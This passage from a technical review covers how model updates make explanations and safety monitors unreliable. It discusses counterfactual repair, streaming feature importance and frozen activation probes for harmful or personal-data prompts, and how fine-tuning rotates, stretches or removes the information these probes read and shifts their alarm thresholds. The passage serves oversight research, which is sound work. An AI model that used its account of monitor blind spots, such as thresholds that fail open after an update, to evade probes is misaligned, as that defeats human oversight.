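The old rankings were still far better than chance, but they were consistently less faithful than fresh ones, and the gap did not change over time. Drift may not be the whole cause, because Isolation Forests split at random, and two forests trained on the same data would also produce somewhat different rankings. Training a second forest on the original data would show how much of the gap comes from retraining alone. Whatever the cause, the full gap appeared in the first window, so an overseer who needs accurate rankings should regenerate them after every update instead of waiting for further drift.

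The original detector's rankings also became 9% less faithful to its decisions between the first and last windows, although the detector had not changed. Its rankings in neighbouring windows still had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so checking only whether rankings look stable could miss this loss. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so the experiment does not show explanations failing while accuracy holds.

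### Repairing counterfactuals

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, propose repairing old counterfactuals in small steps. For each one, the system stores the original input $x_0$, the current counterfactual $x'$, the desired decision $c'$ and a flag $a$ that marks it as active or retired. The classifier $f_t$ keeps learning from a stream, and after every ten new examples the system checks each active counterfactual:

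1. If $f_t(x_0) = c'$, the original input now gets the desired decision without any change, so the system retires the counterfactual.
2. Otherwise, the counterfactual needs repair if $f_t(x') \neq c'$, or if the classifier gives $c'$ a probability below 0.6 at $x'$. The second condition can trigger a repair before the counterfactual fails.
3. The system chooses a direction for the repair. One version moves $x'$ towards nearby recent examples that have the label $c'$ and also get that decision from the classifier. The other version queries the classifier at random points around $x'$ and fits a linear model to find the direction in which the probability of $c'$ rises. It also moves healthy counterfactuals towards recent examples at every 60th check.
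4. The system combines this direction with a pull back towards $x_0$, which limits how much the person would have to change, and takes one short step:

$$x' \leftarrow x' + 0.05\,\frac{2\hat{u} + \hat{r}}{\lVert 2\hat{u} + \hat{r} \rVert}.$$

Here $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{r}$ are unit vectors in the repair direction and the direction back to $x_0$. Features are scaled from 0 to 1, and each check moves the counterfactual by only 0.05, so a sudden update that requires a move of 0.3 would take at least six checks to repair. The method is meant for gradual drift, and the researchers tested it only on synthetic streams.

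On the stream where the true class boundary rotates, 29% of unrepaired counterfactuals were still valid after 2,000 examples with a logistic regression classifier, and 35% with an adaptive Hoeffding tree. On the mildest of the three streams, at least 99% were still valid. Across all the streams, the version that follows recent examples kept 99% to 100% valid, and the version with queries kept 95% to 100%.

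The next table compares repair with recomputing everything, for the rotating stream and the tree. Times cover all runs, and the other figures describe the counterfactuals at the end. The last column gives the share of nearby recent examples with the desired label.

| Method | Runs | Time | Valid | Distance from $x_0$ | Neighbours with desired label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | – | 35% | 0.58 | 37% |
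| Repair towards recent examples | 200 | 2.4 s | 100% | 0.59 | 87% |
| Repair with queries | 200 | 2.8 s | 97% | 0.57 | 91% |
| Recompute: nearest neighbour | 8 | 0.05 s | 100% | 0.30 | 41% |
| Recompute: Growing Spheres | 8 | 2.7 s | 100% | 0.28 | 34% |
| Recompute: RobX | 1 | 8.4 s | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |

Repair was much faster than RobX, a method designed to produce counterfactuals that survive retraining. The nearest-neighbour method, which finds the closest known example with the desired decision, took about half as long per run as repair, and its counterfactuals required about half as much change, but they tend to lie among examples of the other class. An overseer who only needs a valid counterfactual for the current model can recompute it with the nearest-neighbour method. Repair makes more sense when the counterfactual has to resemble typical accepted cases, or when the original method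 is slow or no longer available.

Repair doesn't help an applicant who has already spent six months reaching the old target. The bank could try to issue counterfactuals that survive updates, but Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that success depends heavily on the kind of update. On one medical dataset, 94% of the counterfactuals from a method called APΔS survived small random changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% survived retraining from a different random start. RobX did best, with at least 99.4% surviving every kind of update tested, though its counterfactuals required larger changes to the input. The unrepaired counterfactuals that fell to 29% on the rotating stream also came from RobX, so surviving a single update is weak evidence that a counterfactual will survive long drift.

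Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that robust counterfactuals also push people towards majority behaviour and so disadvantage underrepresented groups. They propose that the model's owner share responsibility for keeping earlier advice valid. Retraining can produce many equally good models, and the owner can deploy one under which that advice still works.

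The original pairs $(x_0, x')$ are useful to an overseer even after they fail. The two points in each pair lie on opposite sides of the old decision boundary, so running both through the new model shows whether the boundary has moved there. Repairing the pairs erases this evidence unless the system also keeps the originals.

### Updating importance scores from a stream

Importance can also describe a model's decisions in general. Permutation feature importance replaces one feature's value with its value from another example and measures how much the model's error rises on average. The usual version needs a fixed model and dataset. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, adapted it to a model that learns from a stream. For each new example, iPFI measures the increase in error $\lambda_t$ from replacing the feature with an earlier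 value, and updates a running average:

$$\hat{\phi}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\phi}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_t.$$

The smoothing rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly old measurements lose their weight. The smoothed value is roughly an average over the last $2/\alpha - 1$ examples. In the paper's experiments, reasonable values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.001 (about 2,000 examples) to 0.01 (about 200).

Suppose an update to a fraud model raises the importance of the card's country from 0.05 to 0.30. Ignoring noise, the estimate $k$ examples later is $0.30 - 0.25(1-\alpha)^k$:

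| Examples since the update | Fast rate, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Slow rate, $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.074 |
| 500 | 0.298 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.208 |
| 3,000 | 0.300 | 0.288 |

The fast estimate covers half the jump in 69 examples and the slow one in 693, but the fast estimate is noisier. If the measurements are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, an estimate's standard deviation settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.035 at the fast rate and 0.011 at the slow one. An overseer could run both, using the fast estimate to notice a jump and the slow one to measure small differences.

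Fumagalli and colleagues also bound the expected error for a changing model $h_t$:

$$|\bar{\phi}_t - \phi(h_t)| \le \delta + \delta_S + O\left((1-\alpha)^t\right).$$

Here $\phi(h_t)$ is the current model's true importance for the feature, and $\bar{\phi}_t$ is the estimate averaged over the random choice of replacement values. The average difference between the current model's predictions and those of any earlier model since the estimate began is at most $\delta$, or $\delta_S$ when a random value replaces the feature. The last term is what remains of the initial error, which fades over time. After a large jump, $\delta$ and $\delta_S$ stay large because the earlier models include those from before the jump, so the bound stays loose even when the estimate has caught up. The proof contains a sharper bound that gives older models less weight. For a single jump, this sharper bound shrinks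 at the same rate as the lag in the table.

The replacement values also need to be recent. In a test on electricity data, the researchers swapped the most important feature with another partway through the stream. Afterwards, the median error was 0.353 when iPFI drew replacements from the whole history and 0.037 when it favoured recent examples.

Permutation importance can underrate a feature if another feature carries the same information. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) divides the credit between such features. For each example, it reveals the features to the model in a random order, credits each one with the resulting reduction in error, and adds the result to the same kind of running average. The scores add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting the average. The paper's theorems cover only a fixed model and unchanging data, where the variance is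 at most proportional to $\alpha$.

The evidence for changing models comes from experiments. When the model and data switched abruptly about every 2,000 examples, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.038. Recomputing the scores from the latest 1,000 examples used 20 times as many model evaluations but had an error of 0.42, because those examples still included some from before the switch.

iSAGE can fill in the hidden features in two ways, and the choice affects what the scores mean. In one synthetic loan dataset, nobody with a salary above 75,000 gets commission. If the hidden commission values ignore salary, commission gets a substantial score. If they are consistent with salary, it gets almost none. An overseer who wants to know what the model uses should choose values that ignore salary, because they reveal that the model has learned to use commission.

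### The same accuracy for different reasons

A model's accuracy can stay the same while the features it relies on change. One example comes from a stream of Australian electricity data used to predict whether the price will rise or fall. The price in the state of Victoria is zero for about the first 20,000 records, and the model starts to use this feature when real values appear. Fumagalli et al. and Muschalik et al. both found that importance scores reveal this change but a plot of the model's performance does not.

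*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 test images that all three classified correctly both times. For each image, it measured the overlap between the regions that an attribution method highlighted as important before and after, dividing the area highlighted both times by the area highlighted at least once. The average overlap ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, depending on the classifier and the method. For one classifier, it was 0.78 with LayerCAM but 0.64 with Grad-CAM++. Some of the apparent change in a classifier's reasons may therefore come from the attribution method, so an overseer should check a large shift with a second method.

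A model's reasons for its predictions can also change when its inputs change but its weights do not. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, trained classifiers to recognise graphs (networks of nodes and links) that contained either of two patterns, then gradually removed the first pattern from the inputs. The first pattern stopped being useful a median of 33 steps before accuracy fell, because the classifier could still use the second, though it no longer had a backup. The explanations did not catch every problem. When the researchers added irrelevant links instead, the classifier's error guarantee failed in all 30 runs without setting off the main explanation-based alarm.

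An overseer therefore needs to track both accuracy and importance. A labelled reference set makes this easier, because the overseer can recompute the importance scores after each update, with no smoothing lag and no wait for new labels. But a reference set can only reveal reasons that affect the model's output on the examples it contains. In a set built from the first 20,000 electricity records, the Victorian price would always be zero. Shuffling these values would change nothing, so the price's permutation importance would stay at zero however heavily the updated model relied on it.

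## How fine-tuning moves what a probe reads

An overseer can check a feature ranking or a counterfactual by running the model and looking at its outputs. A probe depends on the model's internal activations, which an update can rearrange even if the outputs hardly change. The model's later layers can adjust to the new arrangement because they train together with the earlier ones, but a frozen probe is still fitted to the old one.

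A linear probe computes the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

from the activation vector $h$, a fixed list of weights $w$ and a fixed number $b$. Geometrically, it measures how far $h$ lies in the direction of $w$. Movement at right angles to $w$ does not change the score, so the effect of an update depends on the direction in which it moves the activations as well as the distance.

### Shift, stretch, rotation and removal

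A toy model has two activations per prompt, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The activation $h_2$ is 1 for a short prompt and 4 for a long one, and $h_1$ equals $h_2$ for a benign prompt and $h_2 + 2$ for a harmful one. A long benign prompt has a higher $h_1$ than a short harmful one, so no threshold on $h_1$ alone separates the classes. A probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = -1$ raises an alarm when its score, $h_1 - h_2 - 1$, is above 0. Subtracting $h_2$ removes the effect of length, so every benign prompt scores −1 and every harmful prompt scores 1.

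The table shows this frozen probe's scores after four different updates. The last row shows how well a new probe could do on the updated model.

| Prompt | $(h_1, h_2)$ before | Before | Shift | Stretch | Rotation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, short | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Benign, long | (4, 4) | −1 | 1 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Harmful, short | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1.3 | −1 |
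| Harmful, long | (6, 4) | 1 | 3 | −3 | −4.3 | −1 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, refit probe | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The shift adds 2 to $h_1$ for every prompt. The probe still ranks every harmful prompt above every benign one, but now the benign prompts set off the alarm too. The stretch doubles $h_2$, so the probe subtracts the length twice. A long harmful prompt then scores below a short benign one, and no prompt sets off the alarm. The rotation turns every activation vector 30° anticlockwise around the origin and has much the same effect as the stretch. In the removal, the model stops adding 2 for harmful prompts, so harmful and benign prompts of the same length have identical activations.

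Some changes of these kinds are harmless. Adding 2 to both activations would leave every score unchanged, because the additions cancel. Doubling both activations would change the scores but not their order.

Real updates can combine all four changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations that reveal the subject. A bias that is the same for every prompt is a shift. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Ni et al.) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, can rotate the model's representations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined 14 model configurations, including some with altered safety training. Some alterations collapsed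 or rotated the separation between harmful and benign content, while others left it intact.

### What a refit can show

Any combination of shifts, stretches and rotations has the form $h' = Ah + c$, where $A$ is a matrix that can be inverted and $c$ is a fixed vector. A new probe with

$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w, \qquad b' = b - w' \cdot c$$

gives exactly the old scores on the new activations. After the stretch in the example, $w'$ is (1, −0.5), because halving the weight on length makes up for doubling $h_2$. So if an update has only moved the information, there is always a linear probe on the updated model that works as well as the old one did, and a refit with enough labelled prompts should find one. If the update has removed the information, a refit fails too. An overseer can therefore tell the two apart by running both probes on the updated model. In an analysis of public checkpoints,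 Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that the accuracies of frozen and refit probes took different courses during post-training (the training that turns a language model into an assistant).

Refitting a probe is not quite conclusive, whether it succeeds or fails. A refit can fail because it had too few labels, or because the model now stores the information in a form no linear probe can read. It can succeed by relying on a different cue from the old probe, such as a word that gives away the label. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out.

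Refit probes can also hide a loss of margin. If an update shrank the 2 that marks harmful prompts to 0.2, a refit would still have an AUROC of 1, but far less noise would mix up the classes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this by adding random noise to activations until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The probes separated moral from neutral sentences. After LoRA fine-tuning on each of three sets of texts, their peak accuracy was 74% or 75%, but the average noise level they could withstand was 5.6 after fine-tuning on blunt statements such as "Stealing is wrong", compared with 6.9 for moral stories and 7.4 for general text.

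### Duan's benchmark of frozen probes

Duan measured how often ordinary updates degrade frozen probes in two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes monitored whether a prompt is harmful, contains personal data, involves high stakes, or should be refused. The refusal probe had to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The high-stakes prompts came from templates, so they don't represent real traffic well. Each probe used up to 1,000 prompts, 70% of them for training.

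The study covered twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, and three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instruction following, safety, and removing personal data from text. The other four were the same three adapters merged into the weights and a QLoRA version of the safety adapter. Duan trained the probes on activations from the last token of the prompt at six layers, with five probes per layer, each trained on a different subsample of the training prompts.

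Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample is one cell. The full grid would have 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but Gemma lacked public versions for three kinds of quantization, which left 2,520. Duan set three criteria before the full run:

- A cell is eligible if the probe's AUROC on the original model is at least 0.75. All 2,520 cells passed.
- A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.
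- An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, wherever the probe started.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
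| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all quantized models, 1.9% of cells had a large drop. According to Duan, quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is not and can move the internal representation freely. Separate and merged adapters caused large drops in almost exactly the same cells, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the operator serves them. With any cutoff for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07, the share of cells with a large drop stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of LoRA.

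The cells are far from independent, because they cover only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each with 30 closely related probes. This dependence can't explain a gap as wide as 2% to 43%, but the exact rates could easily differ on other models. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because the only QLoRA adapter was trained for safety, while the LoRA figures average three kinds of training.

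The monitors differed from each other almost as much as the updates did:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

These rates understate the risk of fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's cells are quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the personal-data cells had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells. The failure rates also depend on how far above the failure line the probes started, which was only 0.15 for a typical personal-data probe and almost 0.30 for a typical refusal probe.

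Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data probes did so badly. They target a narrow detail of the text, which the model may store in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly trained the model to handle personal data differently. But training a behaviour doesn't always degrade the matching probe. The safety adapter left the refusal probes comparatively stable, although safety training caused most of the damage to the probes for harmful requests. An overseer therefore can't tell which monitors need checking from the purpose of the training alone.

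To test whether the information was still there, Duan refit probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to 0.898. So in most of these cells, fine-tuning had moved the information without removing it. Two-dimensional projections of the activations also showed that the classes were still separate but had moved. Duan also repaired stale probes without labels, by realignment. But 42 cells are a small sample of the benchmark, and the information may have disappeared in a few of them without affecting the median much.

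Choosing a different layer may not protect a probe. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues) found that the middle layers, from 20% to 80% of the network's depth, stay stable while the final layers change most. In Duan's benchmark, though, LoRA damaged probes at most depths, and QLoRA damaged them most near the middle. These findings are compatible because a layer can change little overall and still change in the one direction a probe uses.

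### Probes on a model that keeps training

Duan's adapters make a limited change to a finished model, whereas Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied probes on small models as training continued. Probes matched to the model at one point in its training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, in all six pairs of probe and model. The information was still in the activations. A map of the form $Ah + c$, fitted without labels to pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases Dingeto tried.

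Dingeto then examined what kind of change the map represented. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the drift. Full recovery also needed a change that stretches and mixes the activations along some 16 to 64 independent directions, so an overseer who measures only the angle between old and new directions will miss much of the change. According to another result, listed by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, simple transformations of the representation account in some cases for part of the poor transfer of probes from base to fine-tuned models.

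The same paper describes a clear case of removal. Dingeto used natural-language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation vector in words and another rebuilds the vector from the description. To make the descriptions more faithful, Dingeto trained the watched model to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt vectors. The rebuilt vectors leave out some of the content, so the model learned to leave it out too. Both the old probes and freshly trained ones were less accurate after this training. The model predicted text as well as before, so a test of its general ability would not have revealed the loss.

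### The text and the answer position

A language model computes an activation vector at every token of a prompt, and each vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The vectors at the tokens of a user's text mostly describe that text. The vector at the last token of the prompt also encodes information about the upcoming answer, and post-training is meant to change how the model answers.

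*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes at the two places in six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes classified German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, all short, as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model, tested it on the other, and compared it with a probe trained and tested on the same version.

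The measure was $d'$, the difference between the two classes' average scores divided by their spread. If the scores in each class follow bell curves with equal spread, then $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A fall in $d'$ from 2.5 to 1.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.86.

Probes at the text lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token, the average loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. The result at the text is weaker than it looks because the probes there were already at the highest value the test could measure in 89% of the comparisons for textbook summaries and 67% for newspaper segments. The short chat messages left more room for a loss, but even there the largest loss was 0.16.

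Before each test, Laubrock rescaled the activations using each version's own averages and spreads. This cancels any overall shift and any stretch of individual activations, so the losses at the last token must come from other changes, such as rotation. A frozen monitor would keep its old scaling, so it might lose more.

Some information had also disappeared from the last token. In four of the six model families, for at least one kind of text, probes trained on the final version did worse there than probes trained on the base version. The largest loss in $d'$ was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries. Refitting a monitor at that position would not have fully restored its performance.

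Laubrock also copied activations from one version of a model into another during a computation. The base version of Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, could judge the authorship of textbook summaries slightly better than chance, with a $d'$ of 0.43 for its answers. After supervised fine-tuning, this fell to −0.04. Copying the base version's activations at the tokens after the text into the fine-tuned model raised it to 0.41, but copying those at the text itself did not (−0.11). In Apertus's lower layers, however, the text did account for part of the difference.

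An overseer who wants to know what a user has asked for may therefore do better with a probe on the user's text than with one at the end of the prompt. A probe for what the model is about to do can go in fewer places, because that information may exist only where the model forms its answer. Duan found a larger drop for probes on responses (0.082) than for probes on prompts (0.030), but the test covered only 12 cells.

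### Probes that survive a rotation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos found frozen probes that kept working after much heavier training than Duan's. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model.

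Training rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the frozen probes changed only slightly, by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a separate set of prompts that the probes had never trained on, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The study's uncertainty ranges allow for a small loss, and one extends down to −0.045. Ranking prompts well also didn't prevent false alarms. On the distilled models, the frozen probes at their old thresholds flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

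The two-activation example shows how the difference between the class averages can rotate without harming a probe. If an update adds (2, 2) to every harmful prompt's activation, the difference turns by 27°, from (2, 0) to (4, 2). No score changes, because the addition is perpendicular to $w = (1, -1)$. Tsatsos found signs of this in the distilled models, where the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation. If the classes were round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ would leave a frozen probe with a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that separation, or 82% to 86% for the angles in these models.

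Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts. Across the eight successors, the angle of rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

Small movements can also badly degrade a classifier. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues perturbed the input vectors of a safety classifier by an angle of about 1°. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. These perturbations were artificial, so the result doesn't show what a real update would do. But together with Tsatsos' finding, it suggests that measuring the angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

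Duan and Tsatsos differ partly because of the prompts they chose. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that contain the same alarming words. Duan used XSTest for its refusal monitor, which was the most stable of its four monitors, so the two broadly agree on the distinction they both studied. Tsatsos did not test anything like Duan's personal-data monitor.

The position of the probes may also matter. Tsatsos used plain text without a chat template and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the request. Duan used only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which is much closer to where Laubrock's probes transferred badly. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan's rates cover six fixed layers. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same models, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

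Another kind of probe has kept working through a long stretch of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained small transformer networks on activations from every layer of OLMo-3 7B to predict whether the model would solve a given problem. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one. Linear probes were much weaker from the start, averaging 0.58 on one checkpoint, and probes that worked through a LoRA adapter on the model fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same period. The success of the small transformers may be partly due to the task, because a problem that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for the next. Their success is therefore not good evidence that a linear safety probe would last as long.

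### When the change happens

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning and continues with training on preferences between answers, reinforcement learning or both. Several results suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes a model more than the later stages do. In Laubrock's study, most changes in the models' answers about authorship appeared at the supervised stage. For OLMo 2 on textbook summaries, $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning and ended at −0.44 after two further stages. These figures come from the model's answers, not from probes. There were also exceptions, such as one version of OLMo 3 that declined on the chat messages only during preference training.

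Tsatsos also measured models that had gone through reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test a probe. The result covers only the checkpoints available for those four base models, and longer or more intensive reinforcement learning could move activations further.

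Post-training can make the information a probe needs easier to find. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes for the truth of statements on OLMo-3 before and after post-training. Probes on the post-trained versions made fewer errors than probes on the base model, regardless of how many labels they were trained on. So if a frozen truth probe failed after this post-training, it would be because the information had moved.

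Much of the movement may come very early in an update. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how fine-tuning moves a model along seven directions, each representing a trait. When training adjusted all the weights, the size of this drift levelled off by step 10 in all four model architectures. Five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation in activation changes between training runs. Drift along traits isn't the same as a loss of AUROC, and Dingeto's probes had up to 1,500 steps to decay. But if probes go stale on a similar schedule, an overseer who checks them only at the end of a fine-tuning run could rely on stale readings for almost the whole run.

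## Why an alarm threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Most of the results so far judge a frozen probe by its AUROC, which can't reveal whether the alarm threshold still works.

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the benign prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. Now an update turns every score $s$ into $1.1s + 0.5$. Benign scores have a new mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the threshold is only $(2.33 - 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66$ standard deviations above their mean, and about 4.8% of benign prompts set off the alarm. No two prompts have changed places in the ranking, so the AUROC is the same as before. An update that turns $s$ into $0.9s - 0.5$ also preserves the ranking, but it has the opposite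 effect on the alarm:

| | Before | After $1.1s + 0.5$ | After $0.9s - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.08% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 75% | 91% | 44% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

Each update has the same effect as moving the old model's threshold, to 1.66 in the first case and 3.14 in the second.

### Eighteen tests on public models

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens across 16 updates between public checkpoints. In their first phase, six updates turned a base model into its chat version, and one replaced a base model with a newer base model. The second phase covered four new releases of chat models and five single steps of post-training. They ran two of the first-phase updates on two sets of prompts, which makes 18 cells, each pairing an update with a prompt set.

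For each cell, they trained five linear probes for harmful prompts on the old model and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the new model. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it.

A threshold counts as failing closed if the false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls to half or less. Of the 18 cells, ten failed closed, one failed open, and seven stayed between these limits. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in every cell. The table shows seven of the 18 cells, with the new false-positive rate as a multiple of the old one.

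| Update | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | × 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
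| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | × 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple is above 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate draws. A service with a million benign prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, as it did in every cell that failed closed, so the damage in those cells was extra false alarms.

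The last row is more dangerous, because the probe missed almost two-thirds of harmful prompts after the update. False alarms fell to about an eighteenth of their old level, so an overseer who looked only at the number of alarms could easily think the monitor had improved. But this is the only cell that failed open, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

Four of the eleven failures were borderline because they at least doubled the false-positive rate on average, but not in every random draw. The failures aren't limited to linear probes. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network as the probe in the nine first-phase cells, seven failed closed, compared with eight for the linear probe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in six fine-tuned models. Frozen probes kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995 in 72 cells, but in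 49 of those cells their accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or less.

### Which updates move the threshold

Eight of the eleven failures came from the first phase, where every update started from a base model. Starting from a base model may have caused them, but the phases also differed in prompt format and in which tokens the probes read. In two of the three second-phase failures, the model's input text changed along with the weights.

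Some evidence comes from *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper that became public in October 2026. According to Shire and Kim, it trained probes on the base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate, and applied the probes to the other checkpoints. The rankings survived, but the thresholds drifted. The drift was smaller when the starting checkpoint had already been through post-training, which fits the difference between Shire and Kim's two phases. They also describe two other anonymous submissions with related findings. In one, post-training mostly shifted the scores of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. In the other, pruning a model (removing some of its weights) made a frozen probe for harmful prompts raise fewer alarms.

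The subject of the training data also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA separately on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with the safety data. The safety training moved benign prompts slightly towards the harmful side of the probe, while the general training hardly did. Each dataset had only one training run, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

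Similar activations don't guarantee that an alarm threshold will still work, either. Linear CKA measures the similarity of two sets of activations, and equals 1 if they differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

The false-positive rate may rise sharply for particular prompts even when the overall rate is steady. From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate on general benign prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, 2.2 times as often. Students, novelists and security staff who write such prompts would have noticed the change long before it showed up in the overall rate.

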